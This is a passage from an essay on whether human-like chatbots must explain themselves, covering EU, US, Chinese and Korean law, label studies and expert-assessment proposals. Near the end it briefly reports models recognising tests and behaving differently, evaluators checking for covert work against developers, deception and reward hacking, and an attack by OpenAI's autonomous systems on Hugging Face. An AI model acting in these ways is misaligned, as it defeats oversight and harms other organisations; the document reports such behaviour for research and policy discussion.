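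It is less clear when people can start to use this right. The *Enlightenment 4.0 Consumer manual* (2025), from Austria's social affairs ministry (Sozialministerium), gave the date as 2 August 2026, when most of the Act was due to apply. The EU amended the Act in July 2026. The general date stayed the same, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) notes, but the requirements for the high-risk systems in Annex III moved to 2 December 2027.

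Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, shows that the postponement covers Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III. The postponement doesn't mention Article 86, which is in Chapter IX, so on one reading the right under that article has existed since August 2026. But the postponed sections include the rule that classifies systems as high-risk. On another reading, no system on the list is legally high-risk until December 2027, so nobody can invoke Article 86 before then.

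The EU's official reasons for the delay, published on EUR-Lex, are that technical standards and national authorities were not ready. A public office hardly needs a technical standard to explain why it refused someone's application, which favours the earlier date. There is also a good argument for the later date. Some systems on the list escape the high-risk category because they pose no significant risk, and the rule for deciding which ones is among the postponed sections. A court may have to decide which date applies.

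### The credit-score ruling

Europeans may already have a right to an explanation under an older law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). It restricts decisions that a machine makes alone if they have legal or similarly significant effects. Where it permits such decisions, people can contest the result, give their own view and ask for a human to intervene. They can also request meaningful information about the logic involved.

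The word "explanation" appears only in the GDPR's preamble, which does not create rights by itself. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (2026) reports that scholars have therefore disagreed about whether people can demand an explanation of a particular decision or only general information.

The Court of Justice of the European Union, the EU's highest court, largely answered this in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* on 27 February 2025. A mobile phone operator in Austria had refused a customer a contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet rated her credit as insufficient. The court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), says she was entitled to an explanation of how the decision was made, and that the explanation had to enable her to understand and challenge the decision.

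The Court of Justice of the European Union's judgment in *CK v Magistrat der Stadt Wien* (2025) requires a company to describe the procedure and principles it actually applied to the person's data. Handing over a complicated formula is not enough. The court suggests that telling the person to what extent different data would have led to a different result could be enough. This closely resembles the counterfactual explanations that Wachter and colleagues proposed in 2017. MLex's *Individuals must get understandable information on credit-score workings, top EU court says* (2025) reports that a company that believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret must take the matter to an authority or court, which weighs the interests on both sides.

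The word "actually" means that the explanation must match what the system did with the person's data. A convincing account that a language model wrote afterwards would not be enough unless it met that requirement. The owner of an ordinary scoring program can usually meet it by looking up how the program weighs income or past debts. A company that let a language model decide alone would find this much harder, since nobody can list the steps by which the model reached its answer. The company might still offer a counterfactual by changing the applicant's data and running the model again.

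Günther and colleagues argue that their explanation cards, which list the conditions under which a counterfactual holds, could help companies meet the AI Act's requirements. The cards would also move responsibility from the applicant to the company, which would have to say in advance what people can and cannot conclude from its explanation.

### A refused refund and a refused benefit

Suppose a city's housing office uses a chatbot to interview applicants for help with their rent. One applicant mentions that his brother sometimes sleeps on the sofa. The chatbot's summary lists two adults in the household and recommends refusal because their joint income is over the limit. An official reads the summary and signs the refusal.

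The chatbot must tell the man that it is an AI, just as Emma must tell the customer with the kettle. But unlike Emma, it judges whether people are eligible for essential public benefits, and systems that do this are on the Annex III list. Once Article 86 applies, the man can ask the city for an explanation. The city would have to tell him that a chatbot had interviewed him and recommended the refusal, and that the decision was based on a household of two adults whose income was too high. He could then point out that his brother lives elsewhere.

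The city would probably not have to explain why the model had turned an occasional visitor into a resident. Article 86 requires an explanation of the system's role and the elements of the decision, but doesn't mention what happened inside the network. That may be enough for this man, who only needs to know which fact was wrong in order to correct it. An engineer who wants to prevent the same mistake for other applicants would need to know why the model made it.

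A partial answer could still hurt him. If he had also applied too late, a letter that mentioned only the income would lead him to correct that and be rejected again. In experiments, Arunkumar found this fault in many explanations written by language models. "The main elements of the decision" should cover every reason that would have been sufficient on its own, though the Act doesn't state this explicitly.

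Whether the man can also rely on the GDPR depends on what the official did, because the GDPR's rule applies to decisions based "solely" on automated processing. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) gives the example of a bank employee who refuses a loan on an AI system's recommendation. The rule applies if the employee merely rubber-stamps the recommendation, but not if they really consider the case.

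The Court of Justice narrowed this loophole in 2023 in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit-rating company. According to Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, the court held that a credit score can count as an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it when deciding about a contract. By analogy, the chatbot's recommendation might count if the official almost always follows it. Article 86 avoids this dispute because it covers any decision based on a system's output, even if a human made it. It applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right, so it mainly fills the gap left by the word "solely".

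The table compares the two cases.

| Rule | Refused kettle refund | Refused rent support |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 50(1) | Emma must disclose that it is an AI | The chatbot must disclose that it is an AI |
| AI Act, Article 86 | No right, because refunds are not on the list | The city must explain the chatbot's role and the main elements of the decision |
| GDPR | Probably no right, because the effect on her is too small | The city must explain how it used his data, if the official relied heavily on the chatbot |

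The customer can still insist on a remedy for her broken kettle without finding out why Emma refused. EU law makes sellers liable for faulty goods for at least two years, and Emma's refusal cannot cancel the shop's obligations.

### American states

American states have concentrated on companion chatbots, which people use for friendship, romance or emotional support. *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) counted twelve state laws on these chatbots at the start of September. The laws in New York, California and Hawaii were already in effect, and those in Colorado, Connecticut, Georgia, Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska, Oregon, Rhode Island and Washington take effect in 2027.

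Most of these laws apply only to chatbots that have human-like traits and keep up a relationship over several conversations. Five states define chatbots more broadly to include any bot that "simulates human conversation and interaction". But every law except Hawaii's exempts chatbots that serve business purposes, so most would not cover Emma, however human it sounded.

All twelve require providers to tell users clearly that they are talking to an AI. Some states require this notice only once, while others require providers to repeat it during long conversations. New York's original companion law, for example, requires a reminder at least every three hours. Washington's law goes furthest by requiring providers to prevent a chatbot from expressly telling any user that it is human. Several other states forbid this only with minors.

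The twelve laws also require providers to respond when a user mentions suicide or self-harm, and most add protections for children, such as limits on sexual content and emotional manipulation. None of the requirements that Tobey and colleagues describe obliges a provider to give reasons for a chatbot's reply. For example, a companion chatbot in Washington that tells a user to leave his job will have to disclose that it is a machine, but these requirements don't entitle him to know why it gave that advice.

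New York added a stricter law for minors on 28 October 2026. LaCasse reports in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill* that it prohibits twelve broad kinds of unsafe feature, including designs in which a chatbot pretends to be human. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, with penalties of up to $25,000 per violation. An analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum told LaCasse that it is unclear where "ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins". A chatbot that says "I know how you feel" might count as pretending to be human, even though it doesn't explicitly claim to be.

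Proposed laws follow a similar pattern. The Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) lists nearly 126 chatbot bills in 37 states. It has categories for provisions such as regular disclosures, independent audits, age checks and emotional systems, but none for explaining a reply.

Older American laws give people a right to know the reasons for certain decisions. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 requires a lender that refuses someone credit to give the specific reasons. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the Supreme Court held that a state must tell people its reasons before it stops their welfare payments. Neither rule mentions AI, but a state that used a chatbot to review welfare cases would still have to give its reasons before stopping payments.

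### China and South Korea

On 27 December 2025, China's internet regulator published draft rules for AI services that imitate human personality and communication and engage people emotionally. Providers would have to tell users clearly that they were talking to an AI, and remind them when they first used the service, when they logged in again, and if they showed signs of dependence. After two hours of continuous use, a pop-up would suggest a break. The final rules may differ in these details. The draft concentrated on disclosure, safety and dependence, and gave users no right to know why the AI gave a particular reply.

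In China, as in Europe, the right to an explanation comes from data-protection law. The Personal Information Protection Law of 2021 lets people demand an explanation of an automated decision that has a major effect on their rights and interests. They can also reject a decision made solely by a machine.

South Korea put both kinds of rule into a single law, the AI Basic Act, which took effect on 22 January 2026. Companies must tell users in advance when a product or service runs on generative AI, which produces text or images, or on "high-impact" AI, which includes systems for screening loans, hiring staff and deciding who is eligible for public services. For high-impact AI only, companies must also prepare and carry out a plan for explaining the system's results, the main criteria behind them and the data used in training. The maximum fine for failing to notify users is 30 million won, roughly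 20,000 dollars, and the government announced a grace period of at least a year before it would impose fines.

The Korean duty to explain applies only as far as an explanation is technically feasible. This limit is sensible, but it lets companies explain less when they don't understand their own systems. A bank that screens loans with fixed rules would have to explain its results in full, while one that used a language model could say that no full explanation exists. Since March 2024, people have also had a separate right under Korea's data-protection law to ask for an explanation of a fully automated decision that significantly affects them.

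### Do labels work?

According to the preamble to the AI Act, disclosure should help people make informed decisions, avoid relying too much on chatbots and adjust their trust to the conversation. Experiments so far suggest that a label can change how people feel about a machine, but they give little reason to think it improves their judgement.

In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), Gallegos and colleagues tested whether labels change how persuasive a message is. They showed 1,601 Americans an AI-generated message about a public policy, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. Some participants were told that an expert AI model wrote the message, some were told that a human policy expert did, and the rest saw no label. The messages moved people's views by an average of 9.74 points on a 100-point scale. Nearly everyone who saw a label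 believed it, yet the labels did not significantly affect how far people changed their minds or how accurate they thought the message was. Calling the AI an expert may have offset some of the distrust that a plainer label would cause. Participants also read only one message and could not talk to the AI, so labels might have a different effect in a long conversation.

A label can greatly reduce sales. Luo and colleagues (2019), in *Machines vs. Humans*, had either a chatbot or a human employee make sales calls to more than 6,200 customers of a financial company. The chatbot sold as much as skilled employees when it did not identify itself, but purchases fell by almost 80 per cent when it disclosed at the start of the call that it was a machine. Customers considered the disclosed chatbot less knowledgeable and less empathetic, although it followed the same tightly structured script. People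 may be more used to chatbots now, so the drop could be smaller.

Customers may have good reasons not to buy a loan from a machine, and without the label they could not act on them, so this result is not an argument against disclosure. It shows that companies can have a strong financial motive to hide the machine, which helps explain why lawmakers have required disclosure. But it also shows that the customers did not adjust their trust to the quality of the call. The judges in Garcia and colleagues' study had a similar bias against moral arguments they attributed to a machine.

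A label can also reduce the comfort people get from a conversation. In *AI can help people feel heard, but an AI label diminishes this impact* (2024), Yin, Jia and Wakslak found that messages from an AI made people feel more heard than messages from other people did. People felt less heard when they learned that a message had come from an AI.

A label that appears on both right and wrong answers can't help a customer tell them apart. The notice above Emma's chat window is the same whether Emma quotes the correct policy or the search program misses the guarantee. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, links to sources did help people reject wrong answers, which is closer to the preamble's aim.

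### Attachment and reminders

Knowing that a chatbot is a machine doesn't prevent people from becoming attached to it. Weizenbaum's secretary, who wanted to be alone with ELIZA, had watched him work on the program for months. *Too human and not human enough* (Laestadius et al., 2022), a study of posts in an online forum for users of the companion app Replika, found that some users had become emotionally dependent on Replika and felt responsible for its needs, although they knew it was a machine. A label at the start of the conversation would have told these users nothing new. The study cannot show how common such dependence is, because people who post in the forum may be unusually attached to the app.

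Several lawmakers have responded by requiring the notice to be repeated. Laestadius and Campos-Castillo dispute this approach in *Reminders that chatbots are not human are risky* (2026). They argue that many people confide in a chatbot because it isn't human and won't judge them, so a reminder may not reduce their attachment and could even encourage them to share more. Someone who is isolated or in distress may find it painful to hear repeatedly that the one companion who seems to care is not a person. They fear that the reminders could deepen loneliness and, in the worst case, contribute to suicidal thoughts.

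The argument draws on related research, not a trial of compulsory reminders, so it shows that the risk is plausible but not how many people it affects. It also concerns users who already know they are talking to a machine. Others may lose sight of this during weeks of intense conversation, and a reminder could help them.

Repeating a disclosure can also lead people to ignore it. The European Commission warns of this "banner blindness" and wants providers to adapt disclosure to the context. Its requirement to disclose when a user asks or seems confused appears better targeted than a reminder every three hours, because it reaches people when they are unsure. But it depends on the chatbot detecting confusion, and a person deeply convinced that their companion is human may never ask.

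## Must a system that passes for human be explainable?

The moral case for explanation depends mainly on what a system can do to people, so it applies to a human official or a credit score as much as to a chatbot. Human likeness adds a different problem, because people tend to explain a humanlike machine's replies by human motives and so start out with an explanation that is probably wrong.

Consider two chatbots that write well enough to pass for human but disclose that they are machines. One is the housing office's benefits adviser, which interviewed a man about help with his rent, counted his visiting brother as a member of the household and recommended refusing it. The other is a companion that a woman has talked to every evening for a year. When she complains about her manager, it replies, "You deserve so much better. I think you should leave," and she resigns the next morning.

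### Reasons for contesting a decision

*The Right to Explanation* (Vredenburgh, 2022) starts with Franz Kafka's novel *The Trial*, in which the authorities arrest and execute a man who never learns the charge. Teachers in Washington, D.C. faced a milder version of this after the city set out to improve its schools in 2009. The city used a complex, proprietary model to help decide which teachers to fire, and those it fired could not find anyone to explain why.

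Vredenburgh argues that people have a strong interest in "informed self-advocacy", which means being able to influence the rules they live under, plan how to meet them and get mistakes corrected.

1. People cannot avoid certain institutions in which others have authority over them, such as courts and welfare offices.
2. These institutions are fair and legitimate only if people can follow their rules and challenge their mistakes.
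3. People can do neither if they don't know the rules or the reasons for a decision.
4. Explanations protect people better than other information would, at a cost that nobody could reasonably reject.
5. The institutions therefore owe people explanations.

The fourth step needs the most defence, because evidence of unfairness alone is easier to provide than an explanation. Vredenburgh discusses Kyle Behm, an American who applied for several low-skilled jobs in 2012 and 2013. Each application involved a personality test, and every employer rejected him. A friend told him that he had scored "red", the lowest result. Behm had bipolar disorder, and his father, a retired lawyer, filed a discrimination complaint. Most people without a lawyer in the family would not have known what the score meant or that they could object to it. They would have needed the employers' reasons for using the test.

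Vredenburgh does not ask for a full account of how each decision came about. It is usually enough to state the rule, the main reasons for applying it, and what people can generally do to satisfy it. In an Australian example, a program estimated welfare recipients' income in each fortnight by spreading their yearly income evenly, then sent debt notices to those who seemed to have earned too much. Suppose a woman earned $2,000 a fortnight for half the year, and nothing in the other half, when she claimed benefits. The program's estimate for every fortnight would be

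(13 × $2,000 + 13 × $0) / 26 = $1,000

so she would appear to owe money for fortnights in which she had earned nothing. She could spot this mistake as soon as she knew the method, without reading any code.

A general rule would help the rent applicant less, because the mistake is in the facts the chatbot supplied, not in the limit on the joint income of the adults in a household. He also needs to know that the chatbot counted two adults.

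He may not need to know how the model came to count them. An article on Verfassungsblog, a website about constitutional law, recommends keeping the standard of explanation that already applies to human officials. The office would have to defend its decision in ordinary language and would remain fully responsible for it, however it was made. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* distinguishes how a system reached a result from the reasons that justify it. If a bank tells a 55-year-old that his age contributed 40 per cent to his rejection, he learns how the model weighed his age, but not whether the bank was entitled to count it.

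This standard suits the applicant well. If the office has to show that his brother lives with him and cannot, the refusal fails whatever happened inside the network. But a justification can hide the real cause. If the model tended to recommend refusal for people with foreign surnames, an official could often find a respectable reason in the file afterwards. To find this out, someone would have to change the surnames in many applications and see whether the recommendations changed.

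In *No right to an explanation*, the philosophers Karlan and Kugelberg deny that people have a right to explanation in most cases and for most kinds of explanation, including explanations of specific bureaucratic decisions. A sceptic could also say that the applicant wants the correct decision, which a fresh interview with a human official might give him without any explanation. But he will ask for another interview only if he suspects a mistake. Explanations also matter to people other than the applicant. According to MINT Research's *Legitimacy, Authority, Democracy, Explanation*, the philosopher Seth Lazar holds that those who govern must exercise their power in a way that people can widely know about and challenge. Correcting mistakes privately would not meet that requirement.

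Human likeness plays no part in this argument. Vredenburgh says that it does not depend on anything unique to algorithms, and Kafka's officials were human. The argument gives the companion's user no claim to an explanation, since the app has no authority over her and she can delete it, whereas losing a job is a serious matter. Vredenburgh does include institutions that unavoidably exercise manipulative power, and a company that deliberately made its users dependent might come close to this. But those users would have a better claim to have the manipulation stopped than to have it explained.

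### What people infer from a good conversation

People judge each other's abilities partly by how they talk. This works fairly well because human abilities tend to go together. Someone who can discuss tenancy law sensibly can usually also count the people in a household. The same inference is unsafe for a language model. Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote fluently about Andrej Karpathy while crediting him with a paper he had not written. Jones and Bergen's interrogators rarely tested knowledge or reasoning, so even a convincing pass is weak evidence of how a system would handle an application for rent support.

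This argument depends partly on human likeness, because people can mistake a chatbot's good manners for good sense, which doesn't happen with a credit-scoring formula. But knowing why the chatbot gave one reply doesn't show how it would treat the next applicant, unless the explanation helps people predict its behaviour. The housing office would learn more by testing it on several hundred past applications with known outcomes. The argument therefore supports a duty to test at least as strongly as a duty to explain, with the amount of testing depending on the stakes.

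Human likeness has more effect on what people assume about motives. If a friend says "I think you should leave", the listener assumes the friend has considered her situation and cares how things turn out. The companion's user will probably explain its advice the same way before anyone offers her another explanation, though the real causes might be a persona prompt that calls for warmth and support, and training that rewarded agreeable replies. Such assumptions seem to be common. In a survey of American adults published in 2024, Colombatto and Fleming found that about two-thirds thought ChatGPT might be conscious to some degree.

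If she asks for reasons, her experience of people may mislead her again. Peters (2022), in *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons*, argues that people who give reasons for their decisions both report on their own minds and commit themselves to thinking and acting accordingly, which philosophers call mindshaping. A friend who says "I told you to leave because your health matters more than money" will feel some pressure to explain the contradiction if she recommends an exhausting but well-paid job a month later. Listeners are therefore often right to use a person's stated reasons to predict what that person will do, even if the reasons were not quite accurate at first.

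Peters argues that programs that explain an AI system's decisions do not regulate themselves like this, so users may give their explanations a kind of trust that only people's explanations deserve. The argument mainly concerns separate explanation programs, which build a simple model that mimics a complicated one. It applies less well to chatbots, because a chatbot's stated reason stays in the conversation and influences its later replies. But a chatbot can still be inconsistent after stating a reason, as when GPT-5.2 contradicted its own principle in the dilemma about the swerving car.

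Neither problem would arise if the companion gave its advice as a printed score, so its human likeness creates a duty that the stakes alone would not. The duty is to correct a false impression or stop encouraging it. A general statement might do this better than an explanation of one reply. For example, the company could tell the user that the app is designed to be supportive, has only her side of the story, and has no stake in what she does.

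### Humans are opaque too

People often don't know why they do things either. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described an experiment in which shoppers chose the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings. The pair on the far right received 40 per cent of the choices and the pair on the far left 12 per cent. None of the shoppers mentioned position when asked for their reasons, and nearly all denied its influence when the researchers suggested it. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often have no direct access to the causes of their judgements, and offer whatever causes seem plausible.

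In a later experiment, which Peters describes, participants chose the more attractive of two faces from photographs. The experimenter then secretly swapped the pictures and asked the participants to justify their choice. Most did not notice the swap, and sincerely gave reasons for preferring a face they had just rejected. Psychologists call such invented but honest accounts confabulation.

These experiments closely resemble the tests in which researchers plant hints for chatbots. The shoppers would have done worse than the chatbots, because chatbots sometimes acknowledge a hint, while no shopper acknowledged the effect of position.

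Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, use evidence of this kind to accuse critics of AI of a double standard. An official who refuses an application has to give practical reasons, such as the applicant's income, but doesn't have to describe what happened in their brain. Zerilli and colleagues think the same kind of explanation should be enough for a machine. They draw on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, in which people explain and predict a system's behaviour by treating it as an agent with beliefs and desires. From this stance, the benefits adviser recommended refusal because it "believed" that the brother lived with the applicant. Zerilli and colleagues worry that some proposed rules for AI demand more than is necessary or even helpful.

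Günther and Kasirzadeh (2021), in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, defend a double standard with two arguments. The first is that engineers can often explain a machine's behaviour by its design, while neuroscientists can rarely do the same for a person. Their example is the crash of Lion Air Flight 610, a Boeing 737 Max, which killed 189 people. The aircraft's automatic stabilising system relied heavily on a single sensor. When the sensor sent a false signal about the aircraft's angle, the system pushed the nose down. Investigators who concluded only that the system "believed" the nose was too high would have missed the fault in the design. The second argument is that people choose how a machine is built, so they are more responsible for its mistakes than for the workings of someone else's brain.

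The same reasoning applies to the benefits adviser. Suppose an engineer discovers that the chatbot has to fill in a summary that has a space for "adults in the home" but none for visitors. The city could use this design explanation to correct the form for everyone without inspecting the model's weights, but the applicant doesn't need it to contest his refusal. The argument therefore justifies demanding more from those who build and run machines, but not necessarily giving every user a longer explanation.

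Günther and Kasirzadeh's second argument is that some systems have no "beliefs" that anyone could put into words. An explanation from the intentional stance is useful only if it reliably predicts behaviour. A network that recognises dogs in photographs might rely on a combination of pixel values such as

*x*₁⁷ × (1 / *x*₂³) × *x*₄ × ∛*x*₅

which does not correspond to any statement about dogs. People could then explain its decisions only by its design.

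This argument is less convincing for chatbots than for image recognition, because treating a chatbot as an agent often helps to predict its behavior. In Mayne and colleagues' tests, the reasons models gave for their verdicts helped to predict the models' behavior on average but were sometimes misleading. The intentional stance therefore works for chatbots, but not reliably.

There are other reasons to treat people and machines differently. Günther and Kasirzadeh mention that people, unlike machines, have a right to privacy that protects them from intrusive inspection. Peters cites the philosopher Jocelyn Maclure, who points out that institutions check human decisions through shared norms and public reasoning. A judge may be wrong about his own motives, but he has to give reasons that a higher court can examine and reject.

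The two sides are closer than the phrase "double standard" suggests. As Günther and Kasirzadeh note, Zerilli and colleagues agree that important decisions should be as transparent as possible when transparency has few drawbacks. Evidence that humans confabulate is a good reply to anyone who demands a complete causal account of every chatbot reply, but not to the rent applicant, who is asking for the kind of reasons a well-run office would expect from its human staff.

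### Is a good record enough?

The philosopher Alex John London argued in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019) that tested accuracy can matter more than explanation. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and they still don't fully understand how lithium treats bipolar disorder. They have also harmed patients by trusting plausible theories about how treatments worked. London therefore wanted careful trials of what a system achieves, and thought that demanding explanations could deprive patients of more accurate tools.

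Peters (2024), in *Living with Uncertainty*, argues that scientific conclusions drawn from observations can always turn out to be wrong, even when only humans are involved, so requiring full transparency from an AI system before believing its results may be too demanding. The British Psychological Society accepts that a solid track record could ease concerns about an algorithm, but stresses that someone must show that it is more accurate than people at the task.

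Suppose the city can show that its benefits chatbot judges 98 per cent of 50,000 yearly applications correctly, whereas officials used to judge 95 per cent correctly. Mistakes would fall from 2,500 to 1,000 a year, which is a strong argument for using the chatbot. But a person whom it has wrongly refused cannot tell from the average that his case is one of the thousand. Aspirin is different because a patient can notice whether the headache has gone. If giving reasons enabled people to find and correct only a third of the remaining mistakes, the number would fall to about 667, so the city has good grounds to provide reasons as well as a tested system.

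A good record is much harder to define for the companion, because there is no agreed answer to whether its user should have resigned. A trial could compare people who use the app for six months with similar people who do not, and measure loneliness, dependence and major decisions they later regret. That would be expensive, but it would be better evidence about the app's safety than any explanation of its motives the companion could generate for its user.

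Tests can also miss dangerous behaviour. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that outsiders who examine only the finished model are too late, because a model can cause harm inside the company long before its release. The risk also depends on the company's monitoring and controls. A model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave differently, which makes a good test result less reassuring and is a reason to examine how the model works as well as what it does.

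### Using only models that people can understand

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued that any explanation of an opaque model must be wrong somewhere. If it matched the model perfectly, "one would not need the original model in the first place" (quoted by Peters). Rudin therefore recommended models simple enough to understand directly. One such model uses three short rules about age, sex and previous offences to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. It was about as accurate as COMPAS, a proprietary program used in American courts that may draw on more than a hundred facts.

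The obvious reply to Rudin is that no interpretable model converses nearly as well as a language model. Rudin's evidence comes mainly from tables of meaningful facts, such as a defendant's age and criminal record, where simple models often do well. The best-known chatbot that people can understand completely is ELIZA, which would be of little use to someone applying for rent assistance.

But an ordinary program could apply the written rules on rent support, as it could with refunds, and leave only the interview to the chatbot. The chatbot could then show the applicant a short list of the facts it collected, including "Adults living in your home: 2", and ask him to correct it. He would catch the mistake about his brother before it did any harm, and nobody would need to explain the language model. An official would still have to handle some cases, because some facts, such as whether a couple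 has really separated, are harder to put in a list.

No similar solution exists for the companion, because conversation is the whole product and leaves no separate decision for a simpler program to make.

### Five proposals

The main proposals differ in what they offer and to whom.

| Proposal | Who receives what | Possible now? | Strongest objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| A label only | All users learn that they are talking to a machine | Yes | Nobody can use a label to correct a wrong reply |
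| Reasons on demand | People affected by a consequential reply get reasons they can check | Yes, if rules and records support the reply; otherwise only in part | The model may invent convincing reasons |
| Explanation for expert assessors | Assessors get access to models and records, and the public gets edited reports | Yes, in a limited form | The developer controls the access, and users learn nothing about their own cases |
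| No deployment without interpretability | Users get only systems whose workings researchers understand | Not for language models | It would withdraw useful systems, and nobody has defined how much understanding is enough |
| Less human-like design | All users get a system that does not present itself as a person | Yes | A machine that sounds like a machine can be just as wrong |

A label disclosing that a chatbot is software is easy to add, and the law in many places already requires one. Both chatbots have one. The companion's user can bear in mind that she is confiding in software, and the rent applicant may take more care to be precise, but neither can learn from the label why the chatbot said what it did.

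Reasons on demand would help the applicant most. The city could give him the household size, the income it used, the limit, and any other ground that would have been enough to refuse him. It is harder to decide which of the companion's replies are consequential, because the company cannot know which advice a user will act on. It could treat all advice about work, money, health and relationships as consequential. If the user then asked why she should leave her job, the easiest answer to give would be the companion's own account, which might be persuasive and false. The company could more safely show her the instructions that set the companion's character and the notes about her that the software had added to the conversation.

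Vredenburgh worried in 2022 that explanations tailored to each person would be too expensive for decision-makers to provide. Chatbots have since made such explanations very cheap to produce, but establishing that they are true is still expensive.

### Explaining the system to experts

Some explanations are too technical for users, or too sensitive for a company to publish, so a developer could give them to outside experts instead. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced such an arrangement on 16 November 2026. Staff from four organisations will work temporarily inside the company: Apollo Research, which tests models for covert misbehaviour; the evaluation group METR; the interpretability company Goodfire; and the non-profit research lab Transluce.

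OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee-like access" for independent evaluators in September. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), he did so after details were disclosed about an attack by OpenAI's autonomous systems on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

Goodfire's task is the closest to explaining how a model works. Its researchers will analyse the inside of OpenAI's models to monitor training and find faults. But their work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, according to the announcement quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026). Goodfire will also publish some findings. Mowshowitz welcomes the help but thinks it looks much like contract work. Goodfire's independence is also in question, since The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of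 Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* reports that OpenAI had considered buying the company. Goodfire reportedly declined.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week pilot, starting in early December, in which Transluce staff will mainly review how well OpenAI's tests detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking (earning a reward in training without doing the task as intended). The staff will be able to read the models' raw written reasoning and many records of past training and tests, but Transluce says their access is not comparable to an employee's. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI and controls its own report, but OpenAI can request redactions, and the agreement forbids publishing results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the complete report.

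A six-person team from Apollo Research will spend four months looking for signs that models could secretly work against their developers' intentions. Apollo may publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors' access is very narrow and none of them can read OpenAI's internal messages, where they might discover problems they had not thought to ask about. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such assessments and it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors over time.

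The companion's user could benefit from such an assessment if her app ran on an OpenAI model. If Transluce found that OpenAI's tests overlooked a model's tendency to manipulate people, OpenAI could improve the tests before the next release. She still would not learn why the companion had told her to resign. The rent applicant would gain less, because the assessors are examining OpenAI's models and safeguards. The city would need its own assessor to examine its instructions, forms and records.

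Vredenburgh also suggests using experts, but hers would serve the people affected, free of charge. An independent adviser with access to the city's records could tell the applicant within minutes that the file lists two adults. This seems more useful for consequential decisions, while assessments inside the developer are better for finding faults that no single user could detect.

### Waiting for interpretability

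A much stricter rule would keep chatbots off the market until researchers could explain how they work. The best argument for it is that a dangerous tendency might lie in a part of the network that nobody understands. The rule would also give companies a strong financial reason to fund interpretability research. But researchers cannot yet explain any leading language model as a whole, so the rule would stop both chatbots.

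This would send the rent applicant back to a human official, who might be slower and make more mistakes. The companion's user would avoid some bad advice but lose whatever comfort the app had given her. Interpretability is also a matter of degree, so lawmakers would have to decide how much is enough. A rule limited to decisions about essential benefits would be more reasonable. The city could comply by using the language model only for the interview.

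### Making machines less like people

Dennett had defended treating machines as if they had beliefs, but he wanted to outlaw machines that pass for people. In *The Problem With Counterfeit People*, an essay in The Atlantic, Dennett (2023) compared them to counterfeit money and called for severe penalties for those who make them or pass them on. Many copiers will not reproduce banknotes because they detect a pattern printed on them, and Dennett hoped that a similar hidden mark would let phones and computers recognise artificial people and warn their users. Treating machines as if they had beliefs is compatible with outlawing those that pass for people, because a chess player can predict a computer by treating it as an opponent who wants to win without mistaking it for a person.

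In *We must build AI for people; not to be a person* (2025), Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft's AI division, argued that an AI should always present itself as an AI and should not claim to have feelings such as shame or jealousy, or to want to live independently. He was mainly worried that people would come to believe that AI systems are conscious and campaign for their rights. He wanted to put limits on AI companions rather than abolish them.

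Dennett's proposal would change little for either chatbot, since both already disclose what they are. A mark that devices could detect would, however, be harder to remove than a line of text. Suleyman's proposal would change the companion a good deal. Instead of "You deserve so much better. I think you should leave", it might write, "You have described several problems with your manager. This app has no information about your finances or other job offers." The user would have less reason to think a friend had considered her situation. She might find the app much less comforting and switch to one that still sounded like a friend.

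Developers could make this change now. Jones and Bergen's persona prompt made GPT-4.5 seem far more human, so instructions evidently make a large difference. But a plainer style may not stop people from assuming the system has human motives, since ELIZA's users attributed understanding to a program that did little more than rearrange their sentences.

Giving the benefits chatbot a plainer style would take almost no effort and might make the applicant less likely to think it disliked him, but he still wouldn't learn from it that the chatbot had counted his brother.
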